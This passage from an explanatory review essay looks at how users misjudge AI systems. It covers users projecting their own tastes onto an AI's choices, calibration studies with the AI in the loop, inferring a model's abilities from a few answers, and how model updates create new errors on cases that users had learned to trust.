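| $125 | 0% | 57% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| $150 | 0% | 44% | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| $165 | 0% | 38% | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| $170 | 0% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Self-projection does almost no harm to savers with ordinary tastes, because the AI does suit them. Savers whose tastes lie between about $89 and $167 from the average end up worse off than they would be without the AI. Those just inside the upper limit do worst. A saver $170 from the average never uses the AI, and so loses half as much as one $165 away, a jump described in Proposition 4. Among well-informed savers, by contrast, those with more unusual tastes never do better than those with more ordinary ones.

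If tastes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100, the AI benefits 63% of savers and harms 28%. The remaining 10% or so never use it. The average loss still falls from 0.63 to 0.45, but it would be 0.35 if everyone were well informed.

Personalization can leave people with unusual tastes worse off, even though it fits the AI more closely to them, if it leads them to start delegating. He and colleagues suggest treating θ as the part of a user's taste that the system still misses after adapting to them. Suppose the AI misses a saver's taste by $180, so they don't use it and lose 0.63. An update then adapts the AI to them and reduces the miss to $150. They start delegating, and their average loss rises to 1.20. Even if the update had halved the miss to $90, they would be slightly worse off than before. These results follow from the model if savers keep projecting the same fraction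 of the taste that the system still misses.

Self-projection is a milder mistake than the one behind the accuracy scores, which may make it more likely to turn a real improvement in the AI into a loss for the user. A saver with r = 0.15 would already be delegating to almost any available AI. At ρ = 0.4, a saver starts delegating only when the AI's typical error falls below 1.67 times that of their habit, which an ordinary update might achieve.

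### From wrong predictions to bad delegation

He and colleagues measured only predictions. Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, so it can't show that people delegate too much or that delegating makes them worse off.

A wrong prediction also doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects too small a loss. In the model, users feel certain about what the AI will do, but a real participant might predict 30 tokens, think that 0 or 60 was quite possible, and so be wary of delegating. The payment rule rewarded a good guess and did not measure how sure participants were.

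The participants had good reason to be unsure, because models differ a great deal. He and colleagues also gave the problems to three other models. In the 100-token problem, GPT-4o gave 49 tokens, GPT-4o-mini 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash nothing. The participants' prediction of 32 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini, with an accuracy score of 0.94. A user who would give 27 tokens, and who thought each of the four models was equally likely to be the one in use, would expect a typical gap of 35 tokens between the model's choice and their own. The actual gap for GPT-4o is 22, so this uncertainty would, if anything, lead the user to delegate to GPT-4o too little.

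Self-projection may not be a mistake either. Someone who knows only that chatbots learn from human writing could reasonably treat their own choice as weak evidence of what a chatbot would do, so their prediction would follow their own choice even if they had the odds right.

The problems on which all four models agreed are better evidence of misperception. When asked how many tokens in 60 days would be worth as much as 150 in 30 days, people answered 300 on average, and the models gave answers from 150 to 224. Participants predicted that the AI would answer 282. In the guessing game, the models chose between 22 and 34, while participants chose 51 on average and predicted that the AI would choose 49. Uncertainty about which model was in use can't explain these errors, because the predictions were too close to people's own answers whichever of the models He and colleagues tried was in use.

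But a user might do well to let the AI decide these problems. In the guessing game, the target was two-thirds of the participants' average guess, or 34, so GPT-4o's guess of 24 was closer than the typical participant's 51. Someone who wants twice the money for waiting one more month may, on reflection, prefer the AI's answer. When the AI chooses differently from the user, the user is worse off only if their own choice would have served their aims better. That is easier to assume for giving money away than for a guessing game.

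### Newer and personalized systems

GPT-4o is now an old model, and He and colleagues had it answer without reasoning first. They expect self-projection to persist with newer models, because people with different tastes will disagree about what any AI would choose for them. They are less sure that accuracy will stay low, since those models may behave more as people expect.

Other language models share GPT-4o's generosity. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) finds that most models favor equal splits when dividing money and dislike inequality more than people in experiments usually do. However, the models tend to keep more for themselves when the prompt hides the social setting. A user who has correctly learned that an assistant splits things evenly could therefore be wrong again after a change of wording. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studies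 the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. It also finds that behavior varies between models, although it becomes predictable once the amount at stake and the type of opponent are known.

Newer models will not necessarily behave more like the average person. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a system trained to predict text into an assistant. In the Qwen family, the versions without post-training have matched human behavior better with each generation, but post-training now reduces that match by more than it used to. The assistants people use could therefore become either more or less humanlike.

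Users who predict an AI's choices from their own are making a mistake if the AI knows nothing about them. Once it has their instructions or past choices, its decisions should resemble theirs to some extent, and they are mistaken only if they expect too much resemblance. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for AI agents that negotiated for them. Results varied more between these agents than between people negotiating directly, so the prompts evidently carried over personal differences.

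In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, a person's own instructions made the agent only slightly better at matching their choices. Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's earlier choices raised the match by about two more percentage points. Showing the agent two well-chosen past decisions worked about as well as the person's own instructions. When an agent received both instructions and past choices, and they pointed to different lotteries, it followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and 49% of the time if it ran on GPT-5.4. Two people who give the same information to different assistants may therefore get different decisions.

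Agents matched some participants less well than others. Ellis and Huang counted how many times, up to four, each participant broke the standard theory of rational choice under risk, for example by changing their preference between two lotteries when the chances of winning shrank in proportion. Each additional violation lowered the match by 4.1 percentage points for agents with written instructions and by 2.6 points for agents with past choices. As with the savers with unusual tastes, the danger to people who break the theory more often depends on whether they expect the poorer match.

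### Misjudging one's own ability

Users can also be wrong about how well they would do without the AI. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), Caplin, Deming and colleagues asked 732 Americans to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Of these participants, 493 also saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. They knew the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Caplin and colleagues call participants well calibrated if their average confidence is close to their accuracy.

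The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a base of about 65%. It helped less accurate participants more. Among people of equal accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points. People with low accuracy who knew it gained the most, almost 10 points, while accurate but poorly calibrated people gained only about 3.

Most mistakes in this experiment led people to rely too little on the AI. About 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone, and 68% of those with the AI would have scored higher by copying its answers. Overconfidence lowered scores mainly on photographs the AI got right, while underconfidence lowered them mainly on photographs it got wrong. So only the underconfident participants resemble the users in He and colleagues' model, who delegate too much.

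Caplin and colleagues estimate that the AI narrowed the accuracy gap between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. With perfect calibration, the gap would have fallen to 2.3, because the less accurate participants had the most to gain and also tended to misjudge themselves more.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) finds a similar pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate than average gained 0.69 percentage points less from the AI, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. These figures imply that a radiologist one standard deviation above average in accuracy and one below in calibration became about 0.7 points less accurate with the AI.

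That would mean users did worse with the system than without it, but the estimate is based on correlations, and well-calibrated radiologists may differ from others in ways that Martin did not measure. The link with calibration is also less certain than the link with accuracy. When Martin measured calibration separately at different confidence levels, which catches errors that cancel out in the average, the association was weaker and could have been due to chance.

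## Wrong beliefs about which tasks a system can do

The last two sections dealt with users who misjudge how well an AI's choices will suit their tastes, partly because they project those tastes onto it. Taste matters little when a question has a right answer, but users still have to guess which questions the system will get right, so someone who knows its overall accuracy exactly can still give it the wrong tasks.

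People can't test a chatbot on everything they might want from it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes how people see a few answers, infer where else the model will succeed, and choose its tasks accordingly. The paper calls this inference the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). It is the probability that a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′. In the simplest version, the person delegates every question for which this probability is above some threshold.

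### A better model with a worse record

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model gets everything else wrong. The better one also gets multivariable calculus right, but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. Replacing the weaker model with the better one is a uniform improvement, because the better one is at least as good on every question.

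A user learns that the weaker model can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. The user also decides that the better model can do all mathematics, perhaps after watching it solve a multivariable problem, and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the weaker model answers 100 and gets them all right, while the better model answers 300 and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The better model's accuracy on the questions the user gives it is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

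Lower accuracy doesn't by itself make the user worse off, since they also get 100 more right answers. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and an error is worth −k, both compared with not asking the model. The weaker model is then worth 100 to the user, and the better one 200 − 100k. The switch makes the user worse off only if k is above 1, meaning that an error does more harm than a right answer does good. At k = 9, their total falls from 100 to −700. A well-informed user would keep the single-variable questions and get 200 whatever the value of k.

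But k also determines how sure a user should be before delegating. A question that the model gets right with probability p is worth p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

A sensible user therefore needs to be more than 50% sure when k = 1, 90% when k = 9 and 99% when k = 99. The switch harms only users who require a high level of confidence and mistakenly have it about single-variable calculus. A vague hunch that the model is good at mathematics wouldn't make them confident enough.

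Vafa and colleagues prove that the ranking can reverse for any two models where one is at least as good as the other on every question, as long as the better model gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. The ranking reverses if users give the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Because the proof allows any choice of questions, it doesn't show how often reversals happen. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) assume a more specific mistake and reach a parallel result. They show that if workers overestimate an AI's capability, a larger model can lower what they and the AI achieve together.

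### What people infer from a few answers

Vafa and colleagues ran a survey to find out how people generalize. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, which cover academic subjects, law, business and logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgments.

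For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change expectations, and concentrated on those in later rounds. Given one new pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a predictor given only whether the first answer was right. This suggests that people's inferences are fairly regular. People also respond more to failure. By BERT's estimate, the chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

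Impressions can also carry over between different kinds of work. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the simulated AI was worst at grammar, better at travel planning and best at questions about pictures. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. This would have misled anyone who moved from pictures to grammar, although some carryover is reasonable if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

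Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to simulate what people would believe about eight real models after seeing one answer from each, and compared these beliefs with how the models did on 500 sampled pairs of questions. Let y be 1 if the model's second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be the simulated belief that it is right. Each pair then scores

$$yb + k(1-y)(1-b)$$

where k is again the cost of an error relative to the value of a right answer. The researchers divide the average by the highest value that the model could have reached. A model scores 1 if people are certain of success wherever it succeeds and certain of failure wherever it fails.

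| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when users needed 50% or 90% confidence, and worst when they needed 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too widely.

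A gap of 0.013 between GPT-4 and Alpaca is weak evidence for that conclusion. With a different scoring rule, reported in an appendix, GPT-4 is still the best model at 95% and comes last only at 99%. Nobody in the study delegated anything, and the models date from 2023 and early 2024.

The score is also a poor guide to welfare. When errors count 99 times as much as right answers, the score is almost exactly one minus people's average confidence in the wrong answers, which was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. A user who needs to be 99% sure would not delegate a question at 60%, so this misplaced confidence would not harm them, but it still lowers the score. The score also does not reflect GPT-4's fewer errors, because the researchers divide by each model's own maximum. Suppose a small model gets 60 questions in 100 wrong and a large one gets 20 wrong. If people trust each wrong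 answer equally, the two models score about the same under this weighting, although the large one's users face a third as many errors.

Some of GPT-4's fall in the ranking would happen even if people reasoned well. The simulated users don't know which model they are using and judge it by a single answer. GPT-4 is right more often, so they trust it more, including on some questions it will get wrong. The result is better evidence that people couldn't foresee GPT-4's failures than that they would have been better off with Alpaca.

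A smaller comparison in the same paper suggests why people find this difficult. Respondents judged answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether each came from a person or a language model. When they were more confident that the next answer would be right, performance was usually better if a person was answering, but less consistently so if it was a language model.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

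A student who can solve a hard problem can nearly always solve an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect the same of AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests to adults recruited online and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions people found easy and about a fifth of those they found hard.

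Another 911 participants predicted how ChatGPT would do. On average they expected it to get 80% right, which was very close to its actual score. But they overestimated it on the easiest questions, where they expected about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected about 65%. They also raised their opinion of it more after a success on a hard question than after a success on an easy one. Someone who reasons this way about the better model in the calculus example would make the mistake that hurts its user.

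Dreyfuss and Raux model the longer-run effects on a firm that can give an easy task and a hard task either to people or to an AI. The firm believes that a single level of ability determines how well the AI does on both tasks, and that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the AI. It never settles on using the AI for only one of the tasks, even when that would be best. If the AI does better than people at the hard task, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability and must also do better at the easy one. A firm that doesn't use the AI at all may never start, because it sees no results that could change its mind.

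In an experiment based on this model, 117 participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a humanlike logo, 34% of participants gave it all the problems. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did, and the share who chose correctly rose from 55% to 73%. In an earlier and larger sample, the black-box presentation also reduced the share who gave the AI all the problems, but it didn't increase the share who chose correctly, apparently because some participants misjudged which problems were hard for people.

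This over-delegation lowered scores only slightly. A participant could expect 10.1 correct answers out of 20 with people solving every problem, 13.2 with the AI solving every problem, and 14.4 with the AI solving only the hard ones, which is how a well-informed user would have delegated.

An improving AI could do more damage. Dreyfuss and Raux show that a firm reasoning in this way adopts the AI later than it should, then uses it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. They don't calculate whether the firm ends up worse off than before, but the model allows an estimate. Suppose the firm thinks that success depends on ability and difficulty through the simplest logistic curve used in scoring tests, and does equal numbers of both tasks. It then rates the AI above people exactly when

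$$a_E + a_H > h_E + h_H$$

where a and h are the success rates of the AI and of people on the easy (E) and hard (H) tasks. With the human success rates from the experiment, an AI that is equally good at both tasks passes this point at 50.5%. Success on the easy task then drops from 78% to about 51%, while success on the hard task rises from 23% to about 51%.

If the two tasks matter equally, the gain and the loss cancel out, and every later improvement is a net gain. If the easy task is worth twice as much as the hard one, the firm is worse off. Even at the 66% accuracy in the experiment, the firm would be worse off than with no AI if an easy task were worth more than 3.6 times as much as a hard one. An easy task can be worth that much more when a mistake would do serious harm, as in copying a bank account number or a dose of medicine.

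People who judge AI by human standards may also abandon a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some wrong answers from a parenting chatbot that usually gave good advice. The wrong answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might make an understandable mistake and explain where in the car to install one, or make a strange mistake and recommend baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who saw understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange mistakes. An update that removed only the strange mistakes could therefore raise trust much more than accuracy.

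### Fewer refusals and more errors

In the calculus example, the better model improves on hard questions but still fails easier ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found something similar in real models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as reformatting text. They rated each question's difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it.

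Unlike ChatGPT on the school mathematics questions, these models did worse on questions that people considered harder. The wider range of difficulty may explain the difference, since the additions alone ranged from single-digit to 100-digit numbers. People's judgments of difficulty were therefore a useful guide to where the models would fail, but the models were seldom reliable even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of those right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions and made little progress on easy ones, except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. A user who saw GPT-4 solve problems that GPT-3.5 could not would have been wrong to conclude that it was now reliable on easy ones.

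The newer models also stopped avoiding questions. Early models often refused to answer or produced text that wasn't an answer at all, which wastes a little of the user's time but leaves the task in their hands. Later models almost always gave a plausible answer, so both right and wrong answers became more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model gets 20 of 100 hard questions right, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, while a new one gets 45 right and 55 wrong. If an unnoticed error costs as much as a right answer is worth, the user's total falls from 0 to −10. This isn't a uniform improvement, because the new model makes errors where the old one gave no answer. (The next section deals with errors that updates introduce.)

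Users could avoid these losses by spotting the errors, so Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognized as hard. Such mistakes were rare only for easy additions and for many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so people who use a model for their own work might notice more errors.

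### Models of 2025 and 2026

Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering or use outside tools, and many current systems do both. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on people's expectations with newer models, but tests of the models themselves indicate how wrong those expectations would now be.

How hard a task is for people still predicts many AI failures. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people with reasoning models on 160 problems and finds a correlation of 0.67 between the two groups' accuracy. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 85% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved.

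But recent models also solve many problems that people can't. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test using Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. Users who judge such a model by what people find hard will mostly delegate too few hard questions, so they will miss gains rather than suffer losses.

AI models still fail some easy questions. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 questions meant to be trivial for people, though it did not test whether they were. All eight Claude and GPT models failed the same three questions in every run and solved the same ten in every run. One category included questions from both groups. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses 500 everyday questions with two possible answers, and each prompt states the fact that determines the right one. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to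 36.4% for DeepSeek, and 42% of the questions got a wrong answer from at least one of the four models. Experience with one assistant could therefore mislead someone who switches to another.

The gap was wider when models had to act. *ClawBench* (2026) asked agents to complete 153 everyday tasks on live websites. The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3%, and 44.4% of the tasks were completed by none of the eight. These results date from April 2026, and stronger agents released since then should do better. But the same kinds of agent had already scored far higher on controlled tests of web browsing, so those scores would have led users to expect too much on live websites. People may also have too little reason to delegate simple tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) finds that people overestimate the benefits of using AI for such tasks.

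A few good answers from a system are weak evidence that it will do well even on closely related tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) finds that a model's success at predicting one thing from a dataset often doesn't carry over to predicting another, and that subject expertise doesn't explain the differences. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless on every run they finished but failed completely on at least one. Specialists can also disagree widely about what a system can do. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its coauthors estimated the chance that an agent would produce a paper good enough for the original researchers. Their estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

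Models could warn users about likely failures, but they don't judge their own limits well either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 coding tasks, although most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) finds that models taking a graduate economics exam identified the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. Neither result shows how often current models decline to answer, so they don't show whether the trend Zhou and colleagues found has continued.

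A model can become more accurate on average without its failures becoming easier to locate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are alternately 2 and 8 meters apart. The average gap is 5 meters, but the long gaps make up 80% of the bridge, so the gap beneath someone crossing averages 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, but the long gaps are still four times as long as the short ones.

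The user in Gans's model can't see the pylons but knows the true average risk, so they cross only when it is worthwhile. A user who relies on the simple average makes a more harmful mistake. Suppose crossing is worthwhile only if the average gap underfoot is below 6 meters. As engineers add pylons, this user starts to cross when the simple average falls below 6 meters, although the average gap underfoot is still almost 8.2. Until the simple average falls to about 4.4 meters, crossing leaves them worse off than staying on the bank. After that they gain from crossing, even though they still think the bridge is safer than it is.

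## Beliefs made out of date by an update

A user with long experience of a system may know exactly where it fails, and so avoid the mistakes described in the last section. An update can then make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The doctor uses these predictions to choose patients for an expensive support program. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but, unknown to the doctor, makes mistakes on elderly patients.

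Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The doctor accepts the AI's predictions for elderly patients and checks all the others, catching any mistakes. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, so the doctor catches them all. The new version makes only 20, but they are all on elderly patients, so the doctor acts on every one. The update reduces the AI's errors by 60% but increases the number that affect a patient's care from 0 to 20.

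### Compatible updates

Bansal and colleagues borrow a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Let h₁(x) be the old AI's recommendation in case x and h₂(x) the new one's. Let A(x, u) mean that u is the right action in that case, and m(x) that the user trusts the AI there. An update is locally compatible with this user's beliefs if

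$$\forall x:\quad m(x)\wedge A(x,h_1(x)) \;\Rightarrow\; A(x,h_2(x))$$

An update is locally compatible for a user if the new version is right wherever the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old version was right, whether or not anyone trusted it there. A developer can test for global compatibility without knowing what any user believes, and an update that passes is locally compatible for every user.

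Few updates pass in full, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

In the hospital example with the invented numbers, the score is 930/950, or 98%. The score counts all patients equally, but the missing 2% are all patients for whom the doctor trusted the AI. A high score therefore doesn't show that an update is safe for a particular user.

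Local compatibility, on the other hand, requires more than a user needs. An update that corrected ten errors on elderly patients and introduced one would fail the test, but the doctor would still be better off as long as the errors were equally serious. An update's effect on users who don't adjust depends on the total change across the tasks they delegate.

### An experiment with an update halfway through

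To test whether incompatible updates hurt people, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which players sort box-like objects into defective and not defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer for each object. A player who accepts it gains 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. The player can instead press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. This option represents doing the task oneself, where the time spent cancels out the reward.

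Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. At that rate, a player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average, because the gains (0.8 × 4) would equal the losses (0.2 × 16). To make money, a player had to use the result shown after each choice to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

The players, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each sorted 150 objects. After the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the errors stayed on the same kind of object. For another, the update was compatible because the errors narrowed to a subset of those objects, for example from all blue squares to only small ones. For the third, some errors moved to objects that Marvin used to get right.

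Compatible updates raised players' earnings. Players with the incompatible update earned less than they would have with no update, even though their Marvin was more accurate. Their earnings fell after the change and then leveled off as they learned the new pattern.

The payoffs help explain why the incompatible update did so much damage. A player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the update was worth at most 0.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all of Marvin's errors, 15 in every 100 objects, would fall where the player trusted Marvin, and a player who didn't adjust would earn only 0.2 cents per object. Each object sorted with the old beliefs would then cost the player 3 cents compared with before the update, and the player would have to sort 15 objects with the new beliefs to earn that back.

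If updates come often enough, a user's beliefs about the model may never catch up. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash within three and a half months in 2026, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026). But never catching up is the worst case, and most updates are probably much less disruptive.

### Errors that move out of sight

Marvin's errors followed a visible pattern, so the players could in principle learn to avoid all of them. Real errors often have no pattern that the user can see. To separate the two problems, suppose that an old AI is right on 80 of every 100 objects and wrong on the other 20, and that the user can recognize those 20. The user accepts the AI's answers on the 80, does the 20 by hand and, with the game's payoffs, earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

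A new AI is right on 90 of 100 objects, including all 20 that the old one got wrong. Its 10 errors are among the 80 trusted objects, and the user can't tell which they are. If the user carries on as before, they gain 4 cents on 70 objects and lose 16 on 10, an average gain of 1.2 cents per object. Once they have learned how the new AI behaves, their best option is to accept everything, which earns 2.0 cents per object.

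The update therefore costs this user 2.0 cents per object at first. Outdated beliefs account for 0.8 cents of that, and this part of the loss goes away as the user learns. The other 1.2 cents are a lasting loss that even a well-informed user would bear, because the AI's errors are no longer easy to avoid. The table shows variations on the example.

| AI's errors per 100 objects | Earnings per object with old habits | Earnings per object if well informed |
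|---|---|---|
| Old AI: 20, recognizable | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
| New AI: 10, all among the objects the user already did by hand, not recognizable | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| New AI: 10, all among the trusted objects, not recognizable | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| New AI: 10, all among the trusted objects, recognizable | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| New AI: 17, all among the trusted objects, not recognizable | −0.2 | 0.8 |

In the main example (the third row), the outdated belief makes the user delegate too little. The 0.8 cents come from the 20 objects that the user still does by hand, although the new AI gets them all right. Accepting a trusted object still earns 1.5 cents on average, so a well-informed user would keep doing that.

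The last two rows show over-delegation. If the user could recognize the 10 errors but hasn't yet learned to look for them, they lose 1.6 cents by accepting those objects, on top of the 0.8 cents they lose by doing the other 20 by hand. In the last row, the AI has improved from 80% to 83%, but it now fails on more than a fifth of the 80 objects the user trusts it with. That is too many at these payoffs, so the user should do all 80 by hand.

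People who never learned anything about the old AI lose nothing when it is updated. In the main example, someone who accepts every recommendation would earn nothing with the old AI and 2.0 cents with the new one. A user who had carefully worked out when to trust the old AI loses 2.0 cents from the same update. Careful users delegate only where the old AI was already right, so an update can only add errors to those results.

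### Retraining that protects old successes

A classifier normally learns by minimizing a loss L, which is larger the less probability it gives to the right answer. The loss takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

$$L_c = L + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]\,L$$

Here y is the right answer, and the indicator equals 1 if the old version gave it and 0 otherwise. Each case that the old version got right therefore counts 1 + λ times. With a larger λ, the new version keeps more of the old successes, but correcting the old failures gets relatively less weight.

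They tried this on three real prediction problems: whether a convict would commit another crime, whether a patient would die in hospital, and whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan. For each, they trained a classifier on 200 examples and then a replacement on 5,000. With ordinary training, the replacements ranked cases by risk more accurately, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

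The lowest compatibility score came from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicting hospital deaths. The replacement was wrong on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right, which makes a real gain in accuracy unlikely. If the old version was right on a share a of all cases, the new one is wrong on at least 0.6a, so it can be more accurate only if a is below about 63%. Bansal and colleagues measured improvement by how well the classifiers ranked cases, and ranking can improve while the number of correct yes-or-no answers falls. This score therefore probably overstates how much compatibility would be lost with a replacement that gave more correct answers.

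Adding the penalty to the logistic regressions raised compatibility. Over roughly the first half of the range, the new classifiers lost little of their ability to rank cases, but raising compatibility further reduced that ability noticeably more. Two other penalties, which trained the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities, gave worse results because the old classifier was less accurate and so a poor guide to how confident the new one should be.

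No people used these retrained classifiers, and the errors in the game were artificial. The study therefore shows that incompatible updates can hurt people and that retraining can make updates more compatible, but not how much retraining would help people in practice. In the worked example, a compatible update would have protected a user with old habits from a loss by keeping them at 3.2 cents, but they would still have needed to learn what had changed to gain anything from it.

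### New errors in language models

When an update turns a right answer into a wrong one, researchers call it a negative flip. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) measured negative flips in systems that classify text and found them after even the slightest changes in training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reduced them by up to a factor of three by mixing the weights of the old and new models, while keeping the new model's accuracy. Negative flips also appear when developers train language models on human preferences to bring them closer to what people want. *FlipGuard* (2024) proposes a constraint on this training to limit the new errors.

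A model's answers can change a great deal while its average score barely changes. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, trained successive versions of open language models for particular tasks. On a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all questions went from right to wrong. Their method for reducing such reversals gives the new model extra training. Where the model being trained predicts the next piece of text wrongly, it learns from the old version, and otherwise it learns from the new one.

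This reduced negative flips to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Some of the reduction reflects the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer new ones. But total errors fell by only about a quarter, while negative flips fell by 41%, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole reduction.

The method helps little when the old model was poor. Phi 1 solved 3% of a set of school mathematics problems and its successor solved 30%. Training the successor for compatibility removed almost none of its new errors and lowered its score to 27%. Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a new model should avoid replacing one wrong answer with a different wrong answer, because users may have learned to cope with the old error.

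Recent commercial models show the same pattern. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not plausibly explain the change.

| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
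|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

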